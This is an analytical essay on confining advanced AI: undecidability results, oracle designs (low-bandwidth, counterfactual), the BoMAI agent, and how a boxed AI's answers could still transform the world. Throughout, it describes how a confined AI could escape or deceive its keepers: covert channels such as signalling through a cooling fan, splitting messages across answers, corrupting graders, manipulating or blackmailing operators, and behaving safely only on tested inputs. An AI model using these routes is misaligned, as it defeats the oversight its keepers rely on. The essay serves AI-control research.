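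Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that engineers instead build alignment into the architecture, along with a guarantee that the machine always stops after a finite number of steps. A checker could then determine whether any single run was safe by simulating it to the end, provided the simulation included the consequences that mattered. But it might still be unable to show that the machine was safe for every input. Suppose the Goldbach program took one even number greater than 2 at a time and did harm only if that number was not the sum of two primes. It would always stop, but the checker would again have to settle the conjecture to declare it safe for every input.

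### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that no method, including confinement, can give people complete and safe control of a superintelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
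- Aligned control: it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Delegated control: it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

A car that obeys literally may cause a crash, and a car that acts on its own judgement has taken over from the passenger. In Yampolskiy's view, the two kinds of control in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. He supports the case against explicit control with a paradox in which a machine given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or not. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every possible order. But a machine that rejected contradictory orders and followed the rest would still be under control in any sense that matters to its keepers.

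Yampolskiy then collects impossibility results from 13 fields, including voting theory, economics and physics, on the principle that a problem is unsolvable if any necessary part of it is unsolvable. Many of these results rule out only a perfect solution. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can satisfy a certain short list of reasonable conditions, yet countries hold useful elections. Yampolskiy replies that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a judgement about acceptable risk that does not follow from any of the theorems, and it treats a one-in-a-million chance of disaster like a 50% chance.

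Yampolskiy includes Rice's theorem in his list but admits that it applies only to arbitrary programs. He agrees that safety researchers can, in theory, design a particular AI with the properties they want, but he doubts that they will be the ones to create an early AGI. A leading machine-learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people, of whom perhaps 100 attend its safety workshop, so he puts their chance at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, it rises to about 9%. He concludes that there is roughly a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

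Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first AGI. More importantly, the argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. Rice's theorem is about a method that must work for every possible program, while Yampolskiy's 91% refers to one program whose makers paid too little attention to safety. Such a program might be very hard to understand, which is a good reason to worry about it, but Rice's theorem does not show that understanding it is impossible.

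### Later results and their limits

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) questions whether Rice's theorem settles containment, because the theorem applies only to what a program computes. He imagines a machine that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then gives the same outputs as a safe machine. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so containment depends partly on how the machine works. Fox accepts that the question is undecidable if containment means only that the outputs do no harm, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, but he regards it as open under his broader definition.

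He still expects containment to be undecidable. But part of his evidence is a set of role-playing experiments in which people released a simulated AI, and these can show how persuadable people are, but not whether an algorithm exists. His own mathematics gives a better reason for caution, which is that a question about how a program works can also be undecidable, such as whether a program with a given number of states stops on every input.

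Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the most detailed answer to the objection that real computers are finite. He agrees that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search may be hopelessly long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his figure, too many for anyone to examine. He then uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to show that no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether it holds across all finite systems. He thinks people need a guarantee that covers all such systems, because an AI that rewrites itself might next take any form. If its keepers put a firm limit on its hardware, they would need a guarantee only for systems up to that size, which is decidable in principle but may again take far too long.

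Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The theorem applies only to rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which does not rule out proving that a particular changing system is safe. He adds that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

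Gumbau Mezquita's result on testing is easier to apply. Suppose the keepers number the possible inputs and test a few more of them after each change to the machine. He constructs a series of programs, each of which behaves safely on every input tested so far and unsafely on all the rest. The result assumes that the keepers judge the machine only by its behaviour, since anyone who could read and understand the code would see that it was unsafe. He also grants that such a series is unlikely to arise by accident. But a machine that knew which inputs its keepers were going to test could behave this way on purpose.

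## Designs for a confined AI that can be used safely

The impossibility results concern a perfect filter for every possible program. People who defend confinement usually want only useful answers to a limited range of questions from a machine that stays in its box. Drexler took this position in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He regarded superhuman machines as a threat, but thought keepers could examine a confined machine's results before using them.

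The proposal works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. People may be unable to find the two prime factors of a certain thousand-digit number, but if a machine prints them, an ordinary computer can check the answer instantly by multiplying them. The keepers don't have to trust the machine or understand its method. The same is true of a mathematical proof written out so fully that a short program can check every step. Careful keepers would act only on results that had passed a test the machine had no part in designing, unlike the masters in Vinge's story, who act on advice because it seems helpful.

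Many results people would want are harder to check. A drug may do well in a one-year trial but cause cancer after ten years. A program may pass every test and still contain a routine nobody asked for. Someone also has to read a result before judging it, so inspection doesn't protect that person from anything harmful in it.

In his later work, Drexler argued that developers could supply a wide range of advanced abilities as separate AI services, each built for a narrow task, without building a single agent with long-term goals. A service that designs turbine blades needs data on metals and airflow, and its developers can withhold most other information. But some tasks people care about, such as running a company, are not narrow. Somebody who connects enough services to do them may end up with the kind of agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

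### Oracles and the containers they need

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom turned to oracles because the general problem of a superintelligence with flawed goals had proved considerably harder than expected. Their outermost layer of precautions is physical isolation, followed by limits on the questions and answers, and then motivational control, which tries to give the oracle no reason to do anything except answer. If each of three layers failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. With a superintelligence, the failures probably would not be independent, because the same mind would be looking for a way through every layer, and a keeper it had persuaded to help it could open several at once.

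Armstrong conceded that the keepers of an oracle remain vulnerable to manipulation and to traps in its answers, and may come to depend on it. He still considered oracles strictly safer than general AIs, because an AI that can act freely can also send any message an oracle could, so confinement only removes options. This argument compares two otherwise alike machines and leaves out the possibility that people would switch on an oracle sooner because they thought it safe.

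The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave similar advice in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If people knew that superintelligence was only a decade away, he wrote, developers should build an oracle with constrained answers and no internet access instead of a general-purpose agent. But he pointed out that an oracle would have a reason to escape, since outside it could get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people asked it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky objected more broadly that keeping events inside fixed boundaries works better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than your own, and that a powerful optimiser that doesn't share your values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

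Every oracle design also takes a working container for granted. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AGI under test might not only tamper with the results but also copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Babcock's slides for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduce the requirements for a container to seven guarantees:

- It runs only the code its keepers want, in the places they want.
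- It has no unexpected channels in or out.
- Its log files and debugging information are accurate.
- Its tripwires are reliable.
- The keepers can reproduce any run.
- They can reset the machine securely.
- Tests cannot affect one another.

The oracle designs depend on several of these. Limiting the length of answers does little if the machine has a second channel. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan to signal in Morse code. A rule that the machine must start each question afresh requires a reset that leaves no trace of the previous question.

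### An oracle that picks from a list

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, addressed the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to keep a superintelligence from leaking out of its confinement. He proposed a protocol for asking questions and illustrated it with a choice between two lines of cancer research. One will lead to a cure, but each takes three years to test, and the researchers have no reason to prefer either. They ask the AI which to try first, and its answer fits into one bit, the amount of information needed to distinguish between two equally likely possibilities.

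A coin toss could have given the same answer, and if the AI names the wrong line of research, the cure comes three years later, as it would after an unlucky toss. A perfect oracle would save the researchers a year and a half on average compared with the coin. Yampolskiy proposed that experts review each question in advance, and he considered the protocol verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had a full description of it.

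Comparing the AI to a coin toss is less reassuring over many questions. Ten coin tosses all go wrong about once in 1,024 attempts, but a hostile AI could give ten wrong answers on purpose. The keepers would notice such a poor record. They would have more trouble detecting an AI that answered well for years and saved its one wrong answer for the question that mattered most.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed the idea into a general design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one message would lead to its release. An oracle free to write anything would send such a message, so its keepers list answers that they believe cannot lead to an escape, and the oracle must pick one.

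A choice from a list of *N* answers carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A list of 1,024 options therefore allows 10 bits per question, and a hundred such questions allow at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is roughly two short sentences of plain text. A one-megabyte program is 8,000 times as long, so the oracle could not send out a copy of itself this way. The answers could still be very valuable. If one of 1,024 chemical compounds works, researchers who test them in random order will need about 512 tests on average to find it, and a good oracle would reduce that to one.

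The figure of 10 bits is correct only if the keepers have closed every other channel. If the oracle can also choose which of the next 1,024 seconds to reply in, each answer carries 20 bits. The keepers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

To motivate good answers, the oracle's keepers reward it after they see what happens. Suppose the list contains 1,024 companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), where *r* is the final rank of the company the oracle chose. The reward is 1 for choosing the best company, about 0.99 for the tenth best and 0 for the worst. It must be episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise the oracle might spread a dangerous 1,000-bit message across a hundred individually harmless answers.

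Several oracles working on parts of one question can create the same danger. Suppose the keepers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle, this is safe under the design's assumptions. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a message that releases both. Bostrom suggested another use of several oracles, in which they have slightly different code and information, and people see an answer only when all of them agree. This protects against an error or hidden aim that only one oracle has, but similar machines might arrive at the same harmful answer without communicating.

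The keepers also have to choose questions whose answers will not cause the outcomes they predict. If investors learn that the oracle has named a certain company, they may buy its shares and push up the price. The oracle then has an incentive to name whichever company would gain most from being named. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer on the list would be the same whether or not the oracle had answered. They regard questions as worst when an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

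Other questions have no obvious right answer even in hindsight, such as which research project to fund. In that case, the keepers could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective. However, they must fund a second project each time, and the result of a single comparison depends a good deal on which project is picked at random.

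The main objection to a low-bandwidth oracle is that nobody knows how short a dangerous message can be. A limit on bits restricts how many answers the oracle can choose from, but the consequences depend on what people do with the answer. One bit is enough to start a war if the question is whether to launch missiles. Defenders can reply that the keepers write both the question and the list of answers, so they can leave out any option they would not be willing to carry out if it were picked at random. This is good protection when the keepers understand the options, but with a list of 1,024 chemical compounds they may not, and one of the compounds could be a slow poison.

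### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

The second design that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length. It removes the oracle's incentive to influence its readers by never rewarding an answer that people read. A single question proceeds as follows:

1. The keepers ask for a quantity *F* that events will later reveal, such as a company's share price in three months.
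2. The oracle gives an answer *o*, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random event decides, with some small probability, whether to hide the answer permanently. This is an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

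The score must have its highest expected value when the oracle gives its honest estimate. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. A simple choice is −(*F* − *o*)², the negative squared error. If *F* has mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected score is −*v* − (*m* − *o*)². The oracle cannot change *v*, so it does best by answering *o* = *m*, its honest estimate. Because it receives this score only after an erasure, *m* is the value it expects *F* to have if nobody ever reads the answer.

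The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade people to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people can read the message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same argument in a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the message and one in which nobody does. Only events in the second copy affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

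Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the difference between read and unread answers with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If no prediction was published, the companies earned 25, 24, 23, down to 0. If a prediction was published, each company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 and was predicted to earn 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from rounds in which its prediction was erased unread. Its error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if no one read its predictions.

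An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have behaved differently. For the same company it could predict a profit of 10.5, and the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The prediction would be accurate because the oracle had raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy about the actual world to remove this incentive to influence outcomes.

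*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to make the predictions false by acting on them. An oracle that forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its warning gives them the information they need. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the machine uses to plan its answer, so real users never lose one. The drawback is that real events no longer directly test the machine's forecasts for an unread answer.

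The original design makes the oracle less useful to its keepers. If they ask whether a medical treatment works and the answer is erased, they must test the treatment without having seen it, because the automatic system needs a result to compare the answer with. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. If 1% of answers are erased, the keepers need to ask about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers.

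The most obvious limit is that the automatic system must be able to grade the answer. It can grade a prediction of a share price or an election result, but not easily a new theory or a plan for ending a war. The oracle also has an incentive to corrupt the grader, because an answer that did so during an erasure could receive the highest score. The oracle has little room to attempt this if its answer must be a single number. Longer and more useful answers give it more room, although Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow many numbers at once by adding up their scores.

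### The boxed myopic agent

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a design for a confined agent that can work on any task a person can judge. The design starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable hypothesis about the world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would probably discover that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a computer. If it could seize control of the key and keep it, it would get more reward than by doing its work.

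One proposed design is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It works in episodes and is called myopic because it tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining steps score 0. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore final before its actions can affect the outside world, so a plan to take over the world would earn it no additional reward.

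Cohen and colleagues found two gaps in this simple argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it may learn something false. The rewards are also stored in computer memory, which somebody could change later. BoMAI might infer that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number eventually stored in the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence. Under the second, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that alters the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good incentives in a causal diagram do not guarantee good behaviour.

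Their remedy is to have BoMAI give less initial weight to hypotheses that need more memory to simulate the world during an episode. Each additional unit of memory multiplies the weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, a hypothesis that needs ten extra units starts with one ten-billionth of the weight it would otherwise have. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can save memory, and an agent that believes such a model has no incentive to try to change the outside world.

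BoMAI also has a human mentor, separate from the operator, who chooses its actions for an entire episode whenever it expects to learn enough from this. Cohen and colleagues proved three main results:

- *The mentor's role fades.* The probability of calling the mentor falls to zero, and the sum of its squares over all episodes has a finite expected value. A probability of 1/*n* in episode *n* would satisfy this, and would call the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes.
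- *BoMAI does at least as well as the mentor in the long run.* Its expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn.
- *It becomes unambitious.* As β approaches zero, so that the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a model in which outside events cannot affect its current reward.

All three results assume that the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers. The third also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that lets outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true model. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room lets no information out while the door is closed.

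The assumption about memory is the least familiar, and Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they selected the smallest neural network among the better performers. A pendulum described by 3 numbers needed a network layer 8 units wide, and a robot walking over difficult ground, described by 24 numbers, needed 1,600. The trend is far from regular. An easier version of the walking task also had 24 numbers but needed only 400 units, and a car on a hill needed 20 units for 2 numbers. The tasks also differ in kind, whereas the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of both the room and the outside world. Cohen and colleagues did not claim to have settled whether the assumption holds.

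A stronger objection is that the safety result holds only in the limit, with no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious, and a superintelligence might need only one ambitious episode. The first version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), responds with an informal argument that the mentor could teach BoMAI early on that rewards stop when the door opens. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world under many hypotheses. Its designers hope that engineers will carry its safety features over to practical systems, which would need their own analysis.

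Even an unambitious BoMAI would have a reason to deceive the operator, because its reward depends on giving convincing answers. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, since people can find the mistake and try again. After a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, the operator could ask in the next episode for the best case against a new proposal, and become a better judge by reading it. In one variant, two agents in the sealed room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens early. This is meant to make false arguments convince less often, because an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in them. In another variant, the agent aims to make the operator better at predicting events.

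They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This answers blackmail fairly well, but a cure for cancer helps people only if the operator takes it out of the room. People who act on BoMAI's answers are relying on it having had no reason to make those answers harmful, and its indifference to the outside world also means it had no reason to make sure they were safe.

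### Whether the machine wants its score

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI are both safe because certain actions bring them no reward. This gives a machine a reason to avoid those actions only if it acts to get reward. BoMAI does so by definition because its algorithm calculates expected rewards and picks the highest. A practical machine might instead be a neural network that developers trained by rewarding good answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, but it does not determine which goal, if any, the network acquires.

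Suppose developers trained an oracle only on weather forecasts. Forecasts don't change the weather, so a network whose goal was accurate prediction in general would score as well as one whose goal was only the score after an erasure. Their answers would differ if somebody asked about company profits. The first would have a reason to predict 10.5 and make the prediction come true, while the second would predict 6. An oracle that had a goal for the world after its own shutdown would be even more dangerous, because it could use its answer to influence readers after it had stopped running.

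Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that a design that is safe for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is also safe for a weaker one. This is a sound way to deal with uncertainty about the oracle's abilities, but it does not address uncertainty about its motives, because they model the oracle throughout as a reward maximiser.

Erasures give the keepers some protection against an oracle with other motives, provided it cannot predict which answers will be hidden. If the erasure rate were 1% and the oracle manipulated its readers in 100 answers, the automatic system would have a 63% chance of grading at least one of them. If the graded answers were also inaccurate, their poor scores would help train the oracle not to manipulate. But if the oracle needed only one manipulative answer to succeed, that answer would have a 99% chance of reaching its readers.

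The low-bandwidth design is less exposed to this objection. An oracle that can only choose among 1,024 answers transmits at most 10 bits per answer, whatever its motives. Its motives matter again over a series of questions, because it could spread a longer message across its answers, and the episodic reward is supposed to remove its incentive to do so. A secure reset between questions would make such a message harder to build, though a restored copy might still arrive at the same plan. The keepers could also combine the two designs by limiting the oracle to a short list of answers and scoring its choice only after an erasure. This would limit the damage if the incentive failed, but they would lose the long answers that make the counterfactual oracle attractive.

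### Confinement as a temporary supplement

Bostrom recommends boxing and the other forms of capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection. Yampolskiy says it is generally agreed that such methods are at best temporary. In his essay for IAI, he wrote that long-term, secure confinement is unlikely to be possible, but that his own protocol might give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

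One reason to treat confinement as temporary is that the risk of failure accumulates with repeated use. If a box has a 1% chance of failing in each session, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 sessions and a 5% chance of surviving 300. Real sessions would not be independent, and the keepers might repair weaknesses as they found them, but the AI or its successors might also improve. A small risk that people would accept for one important answer can become unacceptable if they use the machine every day.

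This is a reason to spend the sessions on questions whose answers would reduce the need for a box. The keepers could ask for a proof that a proposed AI design has some safety property, written so that a simple program can check it. They would still have to state the property correctly themselves, because a proof of the wrong property could pass every check. Cohen and colleagues see a similar use for an agent like BoMAI, which they think would let people work safely on the other problems that advanced AI creates.

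## How answers alone could transform the world

Even if one of these designs worked perfectly, so that the box never leaked and the keepers never opened it, people would still read the answers and act on them, which could be enough to cause the transition. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise for this argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), although he was mainly interested in escape.

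Chalmers suggested that developers create the first AIs of human level and above in a virtual world whose laws would prevent anything an AI did there from affecting anything outside. The AIs could design better AIs, which could design better ones still, while people watched to see whether the results were benign before giving them access to the real world. Chalmers called this ideal the leakproof singularity, but concluded that a truly leakproof one is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI can be useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. At a minimum they have to observe it, and once they do, information has left the virtual world and affected theirs.

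He also argued that people would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They would withhold human writing and remove any quirks of the virtual world that could lead its inhabitants to infer that somebody had designed it. He expected that a superintelligence would still get out if it wanted to, but he thought the precautions would probably let people study less capable AIs safely at first.

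His premise creates a dilemma even if the AI never escapes. If nobody hears from it, it changes nothing outside its box. But its answers are valuable only if somebody acts differently after reading them, so its keepers cannot benefit from the AI without letting it influence the world through the people who read its answers.

This does not show that the influence must be large. A useful answer can have a small effect, as when a weather forecast leads someone to carry an umbrella. An abrupt transition would require answers that matter a great deal and arrive faster than people can adjust to them. In Chalmers's virtual world, the AIs could go through an entire intelligence explosion, limited only by the computer they ran on, while life outside went on as before. The outside world's own transition would begin when people started to use the results.

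### From a question to a changed world

The route from a sealed box to a changed world has five steps:

1. The keepers ask a question.
2. The machine answers it.
3. People, or programs they trust, check the answer.
4. Somebody uses it, perhaps by running a program, building a device or changing a law.
5. The result gives the keepers better tools and new questions, and they begin again.

A superintelligence shortens the second step directly, but the others may take as long as before. Suppose a team needs one day to frame a question and would take 100 days to answer it unaided, while the machine answers within minutes. The other times in this table are equally invented:

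| Project | Checking | Putting into use | Full round without the machine | Full round with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory process | 10 days | 730 days | 841 days | 741 days |
| Software that people check and install | 10 days | 10 days | 121 days | 21 days |
| Software that programs check and install | minutes | minutes | 101 days | 1 day |

In every row, the machine answers thousands of times faster than the team. The factory's round becomes only 13% faster, and the software team that checks by hand works about six times as fast. Only the team that has automated everything except asking the question works a hundred times as fast. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

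Short rounds matter most when each round improves the next. If every round makes a team's methods 5% better, three rounds a year would improve them by 16%, and 17 a year would more than double them. At one round a day, the same calculation gives methods about 54 million times better within a year.

Hanson, the economist, objected to this kind of reasoning in 1998, arguing that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. Computers had made engineers much more effective for decades, but chip progress had not accelerated because the design problems had also become harder. In his view, a single fall in the cost of thinking would produce a single jump in world output, with no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. His argument holds if the gains shrink. For example, if the first round improves the methods by 5% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the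 one before, all the rounds together improve them by about 64%, however quickly they follow one another. A sudden transition therefore requires both short rounds and gains that don't shrink too quickly, and nobody knows how quickly a superintelligence would use up the easy improvements.

### Where it could be fast and where it would be slow

Rounds can be shortest in software, mathematics and AI design, where the whole cycle can take place on computers. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, describes a small example. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it about 52 times faster.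 A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Researchers can check the result with a stopwatch and a fixed set of tests, then use the new code the same day. The test is narrow, though, because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and speeding up one program 52 times doesn't mean that research as a whole speeds up by the same amount.

AI design is the most important of the three because a confined AI could write the plans for a more capable successor, and its keepers could build it, even if the box never leaked. If they then put the successor in the same box, they would be relying on a box built for a less capable AI.

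Physical work takes longer than producing answers. But in Hanson's 1998 *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Bostrom thought superintelligence might still bring a singularity without nanotechnology, the ability to manufacture almost anything molecule by molecule. The most radical possibilities would presumably not occur, he wrote, and the Earth would not become a giant computer in a few days. But much that is important about the world could still change drastically in a short time, particularly for anyone who considers conscious experience and intelligent thought important.

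That condition affects how strongly the comment supports the claim that answers alone could transform the world. Bostrom would count a great many new minds running on computers as an important change, even if our surroundings looked the same. Someone who counts only changes in how people live would not. Bostrom was also not writing about a confined machine. But he thought that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring a singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain enormously difficult. A confined AI could supply such designs as text. He also expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly, so the lack of it might not delay a transformation for long.

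The philosopher Max More, another of the commentators, expected far more delay. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints his reply along with Bostrom's. More pointed out that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get money and cooperation from slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic similarly concedes that even AIs that design their own successors could not find out early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it.

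The delays More describes apply even more strongly to a confined AI than to a free one, because it can act only through people. But its keepers could ask it for help with some of them, such as which experiment would settle a question soonest or how a company should reorganise to use a new method. Good answers would shorten the slow steps somewhat without removing them. A drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years to check for harm would still take ten years unless somebody found an earlier sign of that harm and proved it reliable.

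### True answers that cause upheaval

A hostile AI could do harm with a false answer, for example by recommending a drug that poisons people slowly. Better tests or an AI with better motives would reduce this danger, but would not prevent the upheaval that can follow a true answer.

Suppose the keepers ask for a fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers, and the machine gives them a method they can test as often as they like. Many of the systems that protect payments and private messages depend on this problem being hard. Anyone who obtained the method could break those systems until engineers replaced them. This could happen even if the machine told the truth, stayed in its box, and had no goal of harming anyone.

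The example also shows a limit of Drexler's proposal to inspect a confined machine's results before using them. A keeper can confirm that an answer is correct without knowing what will happen when others have it. The answers that are easiest to check are also often the ones people can use soonest.

Something similar has already happened with software flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems in the first weeks of a defensive project called Glasswing. The slow part of defending computers used to be finding flaws, but now it was repairing them. An accurate report of a flaw helps the people who have to fix it, but until they do, it would help an attacker just as much.

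Honest answers could also change who has power. In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg argued that a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in all fields at once, because it would lack the necessary specialists and hiring them would make it a large group. An AI that could answer as a specialist in any field would remove much of this obstacle for its keepers, who might number only a dozen.

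Some of the advances the keepers adopted might be harder to understand than any before, as Vinge expected of superhuman progress. The keepers might approve a method because it had passed every test, without knowing why it worked or when it would fail. Even though no one had deceived them, they would struggle to foresee or undo the consequences.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The claims include a proof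 of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

The model was "unreleased" only in the sense that the public could not use it, so it was not in a sealed box. But outside mathematicians were in much the same position as the readers of an oracle, because they could not question the model and had only its written answers and some summaries of its reasoning.

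Checking has been much slower than answering. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the error was in one paper and the other two depended on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

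Even at three hours per manuscript, the whole set would take a single copy of the model about 2,200 hours of thinking, or 90 days. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need nearly 14 years. Lean reduces that work, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem people cared about and decide whether the result is interesting. Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved but could not understand the paper. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

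A year earlier, in October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. He could correct ten claims in a field he knew well, but no individual can check 372 groups of results from across mathematics.

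The manuscripts are good evidence that a machine can produce answers faster than people can absorb them, but poor evidence of sudden change in the wider world, because a proof rarely affects daily life soon after it appears. If the unread answers had been designs for medicines, most would have had to wait for laboratories and trials, whereas a company could have tested many improvements to AI software the same week.

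### AI at work on AI

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so the results of one round can improve the next. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work, but it does not operate without them on any of it.

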